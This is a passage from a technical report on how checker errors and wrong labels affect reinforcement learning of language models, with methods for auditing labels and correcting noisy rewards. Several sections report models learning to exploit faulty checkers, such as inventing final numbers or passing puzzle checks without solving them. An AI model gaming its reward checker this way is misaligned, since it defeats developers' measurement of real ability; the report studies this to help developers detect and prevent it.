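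The third requirement is again that errors be unrelated. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons why medical tests violate this requirement. Two tests may measure the same substance, or the severity of the disease may make all of them less accurate on some patients. Errors in rules and labels can be related for similar reasons. An allowed-valency list compiled from a dataset repeats that dataset's errors, and a difficult problem can mislead both the person who wrote an answer key and a model judge.

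Researchers can add shared errors to the model, but the extra terms can leave more unknowns than the data can determine, as Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) explain in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*. The analyst also has to choose what form the dependence takes, and *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that this choice matters. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well but give very different error rates, and recommends reporting the range. These methods remain in regular use, and according to *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, the World Organisation for Animal Health recommends them for validating tests. When a rule and labels may share errors, it is reasonable to use these methods to decide what to audit first,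 though they are a poor substitute for the audit.

### Confident learning

*Confident learning* looks for wrong labels by comparing them with a model's predictions. Northcutt and colleagues introduced it in *Confident Learning* (2019) and used it to find label problems in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and other well-known datasets. It works in four steps:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and have it predict the labels of the rest, then rotate the parts until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
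2. For each category, average the probability that the model gives to that category over the items labelled with it. This average becomes the category's threshold.
3. Count an item as probably belonging to a category if its probability for that category reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, use the category with the highest probability.
4. Flag items whose probable category differs from their label, and use the counts to estimate how often people mistake each category for each other one.

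Suppose the categories are "valid", with a threshold of 0.9, and "invalid", with a threshold of 0.7. If an item is labeled "valid" but the model gives "invalid" a probability of 0.75, the method flags the item. If that probability is 0.6, the method doesn't flag it, even though the model still gives "invalid" a higher probability than "valid". Separate thresholds allow for a model that is generally more confident about one category than the other.

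The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true category. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) writes this as

$$p(\tilde{y} \mid y^*, x) = p(\tilde{y} \mid y^*)$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the recorded label, $y^*$ the true one and *x* the item itself. Label errors must therefore be random in the sense used here, and real ones often aren't. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, cites a statistical test on Clothing1M, a dataset of clothing images, which found that the errors depend on the individual image. The survey adds that such errors make it harder to identify the correctly labelled examples.

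A consistent mistake is especially hard to find because the model learns it. If annotators usually prefer a US hotline number for users in every country, a model trained on their choices will predict that preference. Confident learning would then tend to flag the few labels that favor a more useful response. A rule can catch these errors because it doesn't learn from the labels.

Many flags are also false alarms. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the flagged images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with labels from many people. The annotators showed no uncertainty about more than 30% of the flagged images, and fewer than a quarter of the flagged images reached the study's threshold for high uncertainty. Human uncertainty isn't the same as a wrong label, so these figures don't give an exact false alarm rate, but they show that a flag is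 weak evidence by itself. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a later study by Northcutt and others, treats the flags as candidates for people to check. It explains that the method can fail if the predicted probability is too low for an item's true category or too high for another one.

Deleting flagged items without checking them can also remove good data, such as correct molecules with rare elements in a chemistry dataset. *The Re-Label Method For Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) recommends returning flagged items to a human, because deleting an example also removes an input that the model still needs to learn from. The method shows the human both the old label and the model's prediction, which saves time but may influence their judgment. Because the human rechecks only disagreements, the method can improve a training set without revealing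 how many errors remain.

### A procedure for a disputed label

None of these methods is enough alone, but a developer can combine them with cheaper checks. The order below puts checks that need only a computer before those that need experts:

| Step | Result that points to the rule | Result that points to the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the rule on the reference data | It rejects far more labels than could plausibly be wrong | It rejects few labels, and nobody fitted it to them |
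| 2. Group the rejections | They share a feature that the rule has to interpret, such as an aromatic ring | They share an origin, such as one annotator or one failed calculation |
| 3. Test the rule on constructed cases | It misjudges cases that resemble the disputed ones | It judges all of them correctly |
| 4. Check the rule's scope | The disputed items lie outside it | The disputed items lie inside it |
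| 5. Consult a blind arbiter | The arbiter agrees with the label | The arbiter agrees with the rule |
| 6. Compare what the rule and the label measure | Neither side is at fault if they measure different properties | Neither side is at fault if they measure different properties |

In the first step, the developer should record the software as well as the verdicts. Xin recommends reporting a checker's version, settings and supporting software, and fixed the version of one supporting program because different versions behave differently. A rejection rate near zero is reassuring only if the rule is independent of the data. If the rule's thresholds or list of allowed values came from the same dataset, the developer should go straight to the constructed cases.

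Grouping helps because the chance that a rejected label is wrong can vary greatly within a dataset. In the first example, 28% of the 680 rejected labels were wrong. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 items are molecules with fused rings, that 2% of the labels are wrong in both groups, and that 450 of the 490 false rejections involve fused rings. Then 19 of the 469 rejected labels for molecules with fused rings are wrong (4%), compared with 171 of the other 211 (81%). The developer should repair the rule for fused rings and check the other rejected labels.

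A developer can test the rule without an arbiter by constructing cases whose correct verdict is known in advance. Some should be correct, such as benzene for a valency rule, or a correct answer reworded without changing its meaning for a mathematics checker. Others should be wrong, such as a carbon atom with a missing bond. The developer can also replace some labels with deliberate errors and count how many the rule rejects. Together, the correct and incorrect cases give rough values for the rates in the opening calculation, although deliberate errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

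A misjudged case counts against the rule only if the rule is supposed to handle it. For the audit of mathematics checkers, Xin made a table of the kinds of input each checker claims to handle, and published it because some of the entries are matters of judgment. Writing down the scope before looking at the rejections makes it harder to excuse them afterwards. If a disputed item is outside the scope, its rejection isn't evidence against its label, as with the alloys that SMACT originally rejected. A rejection within the scope doesn't prove the label wrong, but it is worth having an expert review.

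### Choosing and using an arbiter

An arbiter has to be independent of both the rule and the label. Running the rule again or asking the same annotator again gives little new information, and a language model that helped to write the rule may repeat the rule's errors. Wu and colleagues describe an extreme case from research on automatic program repair. The program under repair was the interpreter for the PHP language, and in some experiments the repaired interpreter was used to help judge its own tests. Even measured data can depend partly on a label, as electron density maps do.

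The arbiter should also judge each item without seeing either verdict. The CDC suggests that a laboratory without its own independent standard send a sample of specimens to another laboratory for blind testing. Someone who knows an item is disputed may look harder for a fault, so the developer should mix the disagreements with the random sample of agreements. The FDA adds that a panel building a new standard should do so independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects the specimens.

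Some items will remain unclear. Wu and colleagues distinguish finding a discrepancy from deciding which side is right, and recommend keeping uncertain judgments in the published results. The developer can then count the unclear items first as rule errors and then as label errors, as the FDA suggests doing both ways for unclear test results. If an arbiter examines 70 disagreements and finds the rule at fault in 55, the label in 8 and no clear answer in 7, the rule is at fault in 55 to 62 cases and the label in 8 to 15.

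If careful arbiters keep reaching opposite conclusions and can explain why, the rule and the label may be measuring different properties. For example, one arbiter may check whether a molecule is at an energy minimum under GFN2-xTB, while another checks under MMFF. Adding more arbiters won't resolve this. The developer has to choose the target property, write it down, and change whichever of the rule and the label was measuring something else.

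### Changing the rule until the data pass

When a rule looks faulty, adding exceptions until it accepts every reference label leaves it unable to find any errors in the dataset. In the first example, this would raise the self-validation rate from 93.2% to 100% by removing 490 false rejections, but also by accepting the 190 wrong labels the rule had caught.

A change to the rule needs a justification other than the higher acceptance rate, such as the chemical reason for exempting metals from charge balance. The developer should also run the revised rule on cases constructed to be wrong, to see how many it now accepts.

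Setting aside part of the reference data before making any changes helps the developer test the revised rule. If the rule accepts 100% of the labels the developer examined but only 94% of the rest, its exceptions probably fit individual items and not a general pattern. This test can't detect a systematic label error, because the error will occur in both parts of the data and an exception that accepts it will appear to work on both.

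Removing every label that the rule rejects also creates false agreement between the two. All the remaining data would pass, but in the first example the developer would have discarded 490 correct labels along with 190 wrong ones. If most of the discarded items were molecules with fused rings, later tests on the cleaned dataset would no longer show that the rule fails on them.

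## What training against an imperfect rule or imperfect labels does

A developer who has measured a rule's error rates can use a simple calculation to predict how much the errors will weaken training, but the prediction holds only if the errors are random. Systematic errors with the same initial rates can be almost harmless or can leave the model unable to do the task.

### The learning signal under random errors

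Let *a* be the false acceptance rate and *b* the false rejection rate. Write *c* = 1 for a correct response and *c* = 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = a + (1-a-b)\,c$$

A wrong response earns *a* on average and a correct one earns 1 − *b*. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the constant *a* cancels out. What remains is the gap between correct and wrong responses:

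$$J = 1-a-b$$

A perfect rule has *J* = 1. At *J* = 0.5, correct responses still earn more than wrong ones, but the gap is half as large. At *J* = 0, the reward is unrelated to correctness, and when *J* is negative, wrong responses earn more than correct ones.

Gupta and Joshi give the error rates that Cai and colleagues measured for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones, so its *J* is 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896. The model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones, so its *J* is 0.502.

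GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which errors change too. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the average update shrinks to a fraction

$$J\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = a + Jp$$

of its error-free size, where *p* is the share of responses that are correct and *q* the share that the checker accepts. For the two MATH-500 checkers, this gives:

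| Correct responses to a problem | Signal kept by the rule | Signal kept by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 23% |
| 50% | 90% | 51% |
| 95% | 55% | 28% |

The judge does worst on hard problems, where its false acceptances far outnumber the correct responses, while the rule does worst on easy problems, where most of its rejections are false. The formula assumes large groups. With eight responses per group, the contrast is smaller, and the judge keeps about 39% of the signal on the hardest problems.

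All of this assumes that errors depend only on whether a response is correct, and that *a* and *b* stay the same throughout training. The second assumption can fail even if nobody changes the checker. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, recognised 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a stronger model's. If a model improves during training, the share of its wrong responses that the judge recognises could fall in the same way.

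### Slower learning or a worse result

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use *J* to predict the whole course of training. If *w* is the share of wrong responses to a problem, their simplest equation is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\,\big[w(1-w)\big]^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* alone determines whether wrong responses become rarer or more common. If *J* is positive, however small, *w* eventually falls to zero. Random errors would then change how fast the model learns but not how good it becomes. The exception is a problem that the model never solves (*w* = 1), because training has no correct response to reinforce.

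Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some of the test verdicts. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| False acceptances | False rejections | *J* | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
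| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The order matches the prediction, and a slightly negative *J* destroyed the model's ability. In the two rows with *J* = 0.3, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections. The division by the standard deviation explains this better than the formula for late training that Rad and colleagues link it to, which predicts the reverse. At the starting accuracy, with eight responses per group, the run with only false rejections keeps about 33% of the signal, and the run with only false acceptances keeps about 27%.

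Every run had the same number of steps, so the experiment can't show whether the noisier runs would eventually have caught up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tried to close the gap by generating more responses per problem, using two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The gap persisted even with much more computation. More responses per problem aren't equivalent to more training steps, so this result weakens the prediction without refuting it.

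The loss can also become permanent when developers penalize the model for moving away from its original version, as many do. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, which is closer to the original model when the reward signal is weaker. Both Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues derive this result, and the latter prove that the final accuracy is strictly lower than with error-free rewards.

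The size of the loss varies greatly between models. El Mansouri and colleagues used such a penalty when they trained models on competition mathematics with 30% false acceptances and 40% false rejections (*J* = 0.3). Qwen3-4B scored 24.9%, compared with 52.2% with error-free rewards, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 52.6%, compared with 52.8%. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs also lacked *clipping*, a standard limit on how far one update can change the model. In a short test, restoring it recovered about six points.

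Other models have tolerated far more noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions (*J* = 0.2), and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30% (*J* = 0.4), although the simple model predicts slower learning rather than collapse at that value.

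### Whole groups and single responses

Even random errors can differ in structure. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python exercises with three tests each. They reversed test results with 10% probability, in four patterns. The score is the average share of tests passed on 90 other exercises, with a small penalty for badly formatted answers.

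| What they reversed together | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| All results for all responses to an exercise | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| One test's results for all responses | 0.893 | 0.881 |
| All results for one response | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| One test's result for one response | 0.854 | 0.852 |

All four patterns have *J* = 0.8, but errors that affected whole groups did much less harm. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage *A* into −*A*. If this happens 10% of the time, the average advantage is 0.9*A* − 0.1*A* = 0.8*A*, so training still moves in the right direction on average.

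Reversing individual verdicts can also create a signal where there should be none. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are wrong and the reward is pass or fail. A correct rule rejects them all, and reversing every verdict makes it accept them all. In both cases the eight rewards are equal, so GRPO gets no signal. But if each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being reversed, there is a 57% chance that the rule accepts at least one response. If it accepts exactly one, that response receives an advantage of +2.65 even though it is no more correct than the others.

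When errors affected whole groups, the average of two late evaluations was about two points lower at a 30% noise rate, and scores dropped substantially at 40%. Each error pattern that affects single responses has only two runs, and even the whole-group results are uncertain by several points. The title's "good enough" therefore fits these settings better than it fits verifiers in general.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

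A model may learn to cause or avoid systematic checking errors, but it can't learn to cause random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied this with sums of three to six decimal numbers, because a program can check those answers exactly. They added errors to the exact checker and trained two models for 500 steps. Before training, the models solved 21% and 16% of the sums at the sampling setting used in training.

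| Errors added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random: rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Systematic: rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Systematic: accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Systematic: accepts anything with feature A | 64.3% | 54.3% |
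| Systematic: accepts anything with feature B | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Features A and B are harmless-looking properties of the text, unrelated to whether the answer is right. The models learned to produce both. With feature A, they still worked through the sums, mostly correctly, but with feature B, they adopted a response style that involved making up the final number.

In most of the exploitable cases, the false acceptance rate rose during training until the checker accepted nearly everything. For the near misses, this took about 50 steps. GRPO then had almost no signal left, so the models stopped improving. With feature B, performance also fell, because the model had replaced sound working with a habit that produced wrong answers.

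Egashira and colleagues predict which will happen using the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a correct checker would give to responses with a particular feature. In the earlier GRPO example, each of the two correct responses has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the six wrong ones has −0.58. A feature that appears in one correct and one wrong response therefore has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while a feature that appears only in wrong responses has −0.58.

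About 60 features of this kind were tested in separate training runs. Common features led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare features with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared, because the correct part of the reward discouraged them before the model could exploit them. A model that had already been instruction-trained never produced feature B, and it learned almost as well as with an exact checker.

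These results explain why an error's structure matters more than its rate. A feature can be rare enough at the start for *J* to be close to 1, but training can still collapse once the model produces it more often. Training can also succeed when *J* starts close to zero, as it did when Egashira and colleagues built a checker that rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, the checker began accepting its correct answers, and training then proceeded normally, though with a delay.

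Removing some of a checker's errors can even make the result worse. A checker that accepted near misses only above the correct answer, or only below it, wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start of training than one that accepted both, but OLMo ended with a lower score. A likely reason is that the one-sided rule trained OLMo to overestimate or underestimate, while the two-sided rule favoured neither.

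These experiments are exact because the task is artificial and the errors are deliberately simple. But models have also found exploitable errors in real judges. Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten runs collapsed when a model trained on mathematics problems against one such judge.

### Rewards that rise without better answers

A rule that works exactly as written can still give a misleading reward, because it checks a stand-in for the target property. Gupta and Joshi describe two experiments with very different results.

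In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff and colleagues used logic puzzles in which a model sees labelled examples and must find the general rule behind them. The checker tested only whether the model's output gave the right labels. Models learned to satisfy it without finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. From about training step 250, the reward kept rising while a stricter measure of success did not. By step 500, the gap between them was 3.5 points out of 10. A checker that also tested the structure of the answer kept the gap near zero.

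In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a model on Python exercises with weak tests. The tests accepted 15.3% of the untrained model's programs that a longer set of tests rejected, although on inspection only about half of these were wrong. Weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other exercises by only 0.2 points. The share of false acceptances didn't grow over 800 training steps.

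Many of the logic puzzles shared a single weakness, so each time the model exploited it successfully, it became more likely to do so on the next puzzle. A weak test for one Python exercise probably misses a particular case, and passing it with an incorrect program teaches the model little about passing other tests. If so, a developer should worry most about gaps that many tasks share. The training reward alone would not have distinguished the two experiments, just as the rising charge-balance reward for Chemeleon2 did not show that its crystals were no better.

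### Training on wrong labels

The formula for *J* also covers wrong labels. If a problem has one correct answer and its label is wrong, even a perfect comparison has *b* = 1, and *a* is the share of wrong responses that repeat the label's mistake. Therefore

$$J = 1 - a - 1 = -a$$

If 40% of the model's wrong responses match the wrong label, *J* is −0.4 and training on that problem teaches the mistake. If none of them match, *J* is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* also makes the point that a label influences training only if the model can produce the answer it contains. A label with one misplaced digit in a twelve-digit answer should therefore do less harm than a label based on a natural misreading of the question, such as the one in BIRD that counts kindergarten pupils.

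By this reasoning, the most harmful labels are mistakes the model already tends to make. Earlier work collected supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used them as labels to train the same model, with surprisingly little harm. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 20 of these labels and found that eight were correct.

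They then checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro looked for every valid answer to each problem, Math-Verify compared the supposedly wrong label with those answers, and GPT-5 re-examined the labels that did not match. This removed the 16.4% of labels mentioned at the start of the report and left 12,769 problems. A final manual check of 100 decisions found no errors, so the first sample of 20 was probably unrepresentative.

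The model trained on the cleaned set, where every label was wrong, scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, and 8.5 and 10.0 points lower on two other sets of competition problems. Averaged over the tests, the gap grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

During training, the model earned more than twice as much reward from the wrong labels as from the correct ones, because it already tended to give the answers in the wrong labels. Its outputs also became less varied. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. With a single attempt, it did better than the untrained model but no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

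The same researchers tested the effect of real mistakes by checking 600 training examples from BIRD and correcting the 372 that had errors. Five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than after training on the originals. The test questions also came from a corrected version of BIRD, and Zhu and Kang's team had reviewed those corrections. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning the reviewers' reading of ambiguous questions, but repairing 62% of the examples should also help a great deal.

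### Score gains from random rewards

If a model improves after training with a rule, that is weak evidence that the rule is good. Gupta and Joshi report that *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have *J* = 0, so the simple model predicts no improvement.

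Researchers disagree about what causes the gain. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which they argue strengthens habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which helps it on MATH-500.

Another group suspects the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group calculates that clipping has too small an effect to explain the result, which they attribute instead to the strength of the original model. They also found gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

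The evidence suggests that remembered answers explain at least part of the gains. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a later set of competition problems, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. But memory doesn't easily explain why random rewards would bring those answers out, so clipping may also contribute.

Random rewards also differ from random labels. A random reward does not depend on the response, whereas a random label rewards the model only when it gives that specific wrong number. Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as labels, and their model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained score.

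A developer can allow for these effects by training one copy of the model with random rewards and another with a reward for format alone. If a new checker raises the score by 22 points and random rewards raise it by 21, the checker has contributed very little. The comparison is more informative when it uses problems published after the model and models from more than one family.

### Correcting rewards for known error rates

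If a developer knows *a* and *b*, a formula can remove the bias from random errors. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward *r* with

$$\hat r = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

If the rule accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, an accepted response receives a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one receives −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. Correct responses then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect rule.

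This changes nothing in ordinary GRPO, which undoes it by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either estimate the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had or use Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/*J*. This doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong, but it gives the reward more weight against the penalty for moving away from the original model. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B scored 65.7% with error-free rewards, 59.8% with the errors in the example above, and 71.0% after the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also prevents overfitting. A simpler possibility is that the corrected run beat the error-free one because its reward had more weight. They could test this by applying the same multiplier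 to the error-free run.

They also used real reward models, whose error rates they estimated on a fifth of the training problems. Gains reached 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 points in programming. The smaller gains are hard to interpret because results seem to vary considerably between runs. In one test, they corrected the rewards but kept GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. They argue that this leaves the advantages unchanged, yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%.

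Cai and colleagues derive a similar correction and a second one that needs only the false rejection rate. They estimate this rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rule's rejections. Gupta and Joshi put the share rechecked at about 10%. When Cai and colleagues added false rejections that depended on format, the second correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gains over the uncorrected rule were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

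This approach fails when labels are wrong. On each affected problem *J* is −*a*, but the correction divides by an average over all problems. That average is usually positive, and dividing by a positive number can't make a misleading reward useful. Zhu and Kang gave the second correction the true error rates for a dataset with 50% wrong labels, and it did no better than ordinary GRPO. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes no published test of either correction against exploitable errors. If the model learned to trigger false acceptances, a fixed estimate of *a* would soon be out of date.

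### Combining two checks

Developers can also combine a rule with a second judge. The simple model predicts what each way of combining them would do. The table uses the two MATH-500 checkers and assumes that their errors are unrelated:

| Reward policy | False acceptances | False rejections | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 |
| Judge alone | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 |
| Accept if either accepts | 33.6% | 1.7% | 0.647 |
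| Accept only if both accept | 0% | 24.9% | 0.751 |
| Leave out responses on which they disagree | 0% | 2.2% | 0.978 |

The third row adds a second check on the answers the rule rejects, as TinyV does. This removes most of the false rejections, but here it lowers *J* because the judge accepts a third of the wrong answers the rule had caught. A judge with the same false rejection rate would have to accept fewer than 8.7% of those wrong answers to improve on the rule. TinyV improved training, so its judge probably accepted few enough, but Gupta and Joshi note that its developers didn't report the rate.

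Requiring both the rule and the reference label to accept a response is safer when one of them has exploitable errors, because a wrong response is then rewarded only if it passes both. This requirement also rejects more correct responses, which usually slows learning without reversing it. It does not prevent the model from exploiting an error that both share.

Related evidence comes from training without an answer key, where the model's most common answer serves as the label. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that also requires a Lean proof of that answer. Training this way gave an average score of 35.4, against 35.6 for training with the true answers. Another method used a much weaker check, and only 25–39% of the answers it accepted were correct. Giving those answers extra weight in the vote helped, but discarding all the others made training worse. Requiring a second check to agree with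 the vote seems to work only if that check rarely rejects correct answers.

Leaving out disputed responses gives the highest *J* in the table, but it discards 23% of the correct responses and 34% of the wrong ones. The discarded responses are unlikely to be a random sample. If the rule can't parse an unusual format, the model gets no feedback on answers in that format. If the model learns to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts but the rule rejects, this method ignores them, whereas requiring both to accept would penalise them.

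When the label itself is in doubt, the developer can leave out the whole problem. Whether this helps depends on how many of the disputed labels are wrong. In the previous section's first example, 28% of the rejected labels were wrong. If 40% of the model's wrong responses repeat the label's mistake, and the reward is otherwise perfect, the average *J* over the disputed problems is

$$0.72 \times 1 - 0.28 \times 0.4 \approx 0.61$$

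so keeping them should help on balance. With the better rule from that example, 79% of the rejected labels were wrong, and the average is 0.21 − 0.79 × 0.4 ≈ −0.11. The developer should then leave the disputed problems out until someone has checked them. Averaging hides the fact that the model still learns the wrong answer to some problems, so a developer who can afford to correct the labels should do so in either case.

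### Using a trusted checker for some of the steps

An accurate checker may be impractical to run at every training step but practical to run at some. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty checker and the exact one. When they used the exact checker in one step out of ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. To prevent collapse, they had to use it in every second step.

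The models usually kept the feature that led the faulty checker to accept wrong responses, but learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty checker then accepted everything and provided no training signal, so the models learned almost entirely from the exact checker. A developer who saw only the faulty checker's rewards would have seen them rise towards 100% in both the successful and the collapsed runs. To tell these runs apart during training, the developer needs an arbiter to judge a fresh sample of responses at regular intervals.
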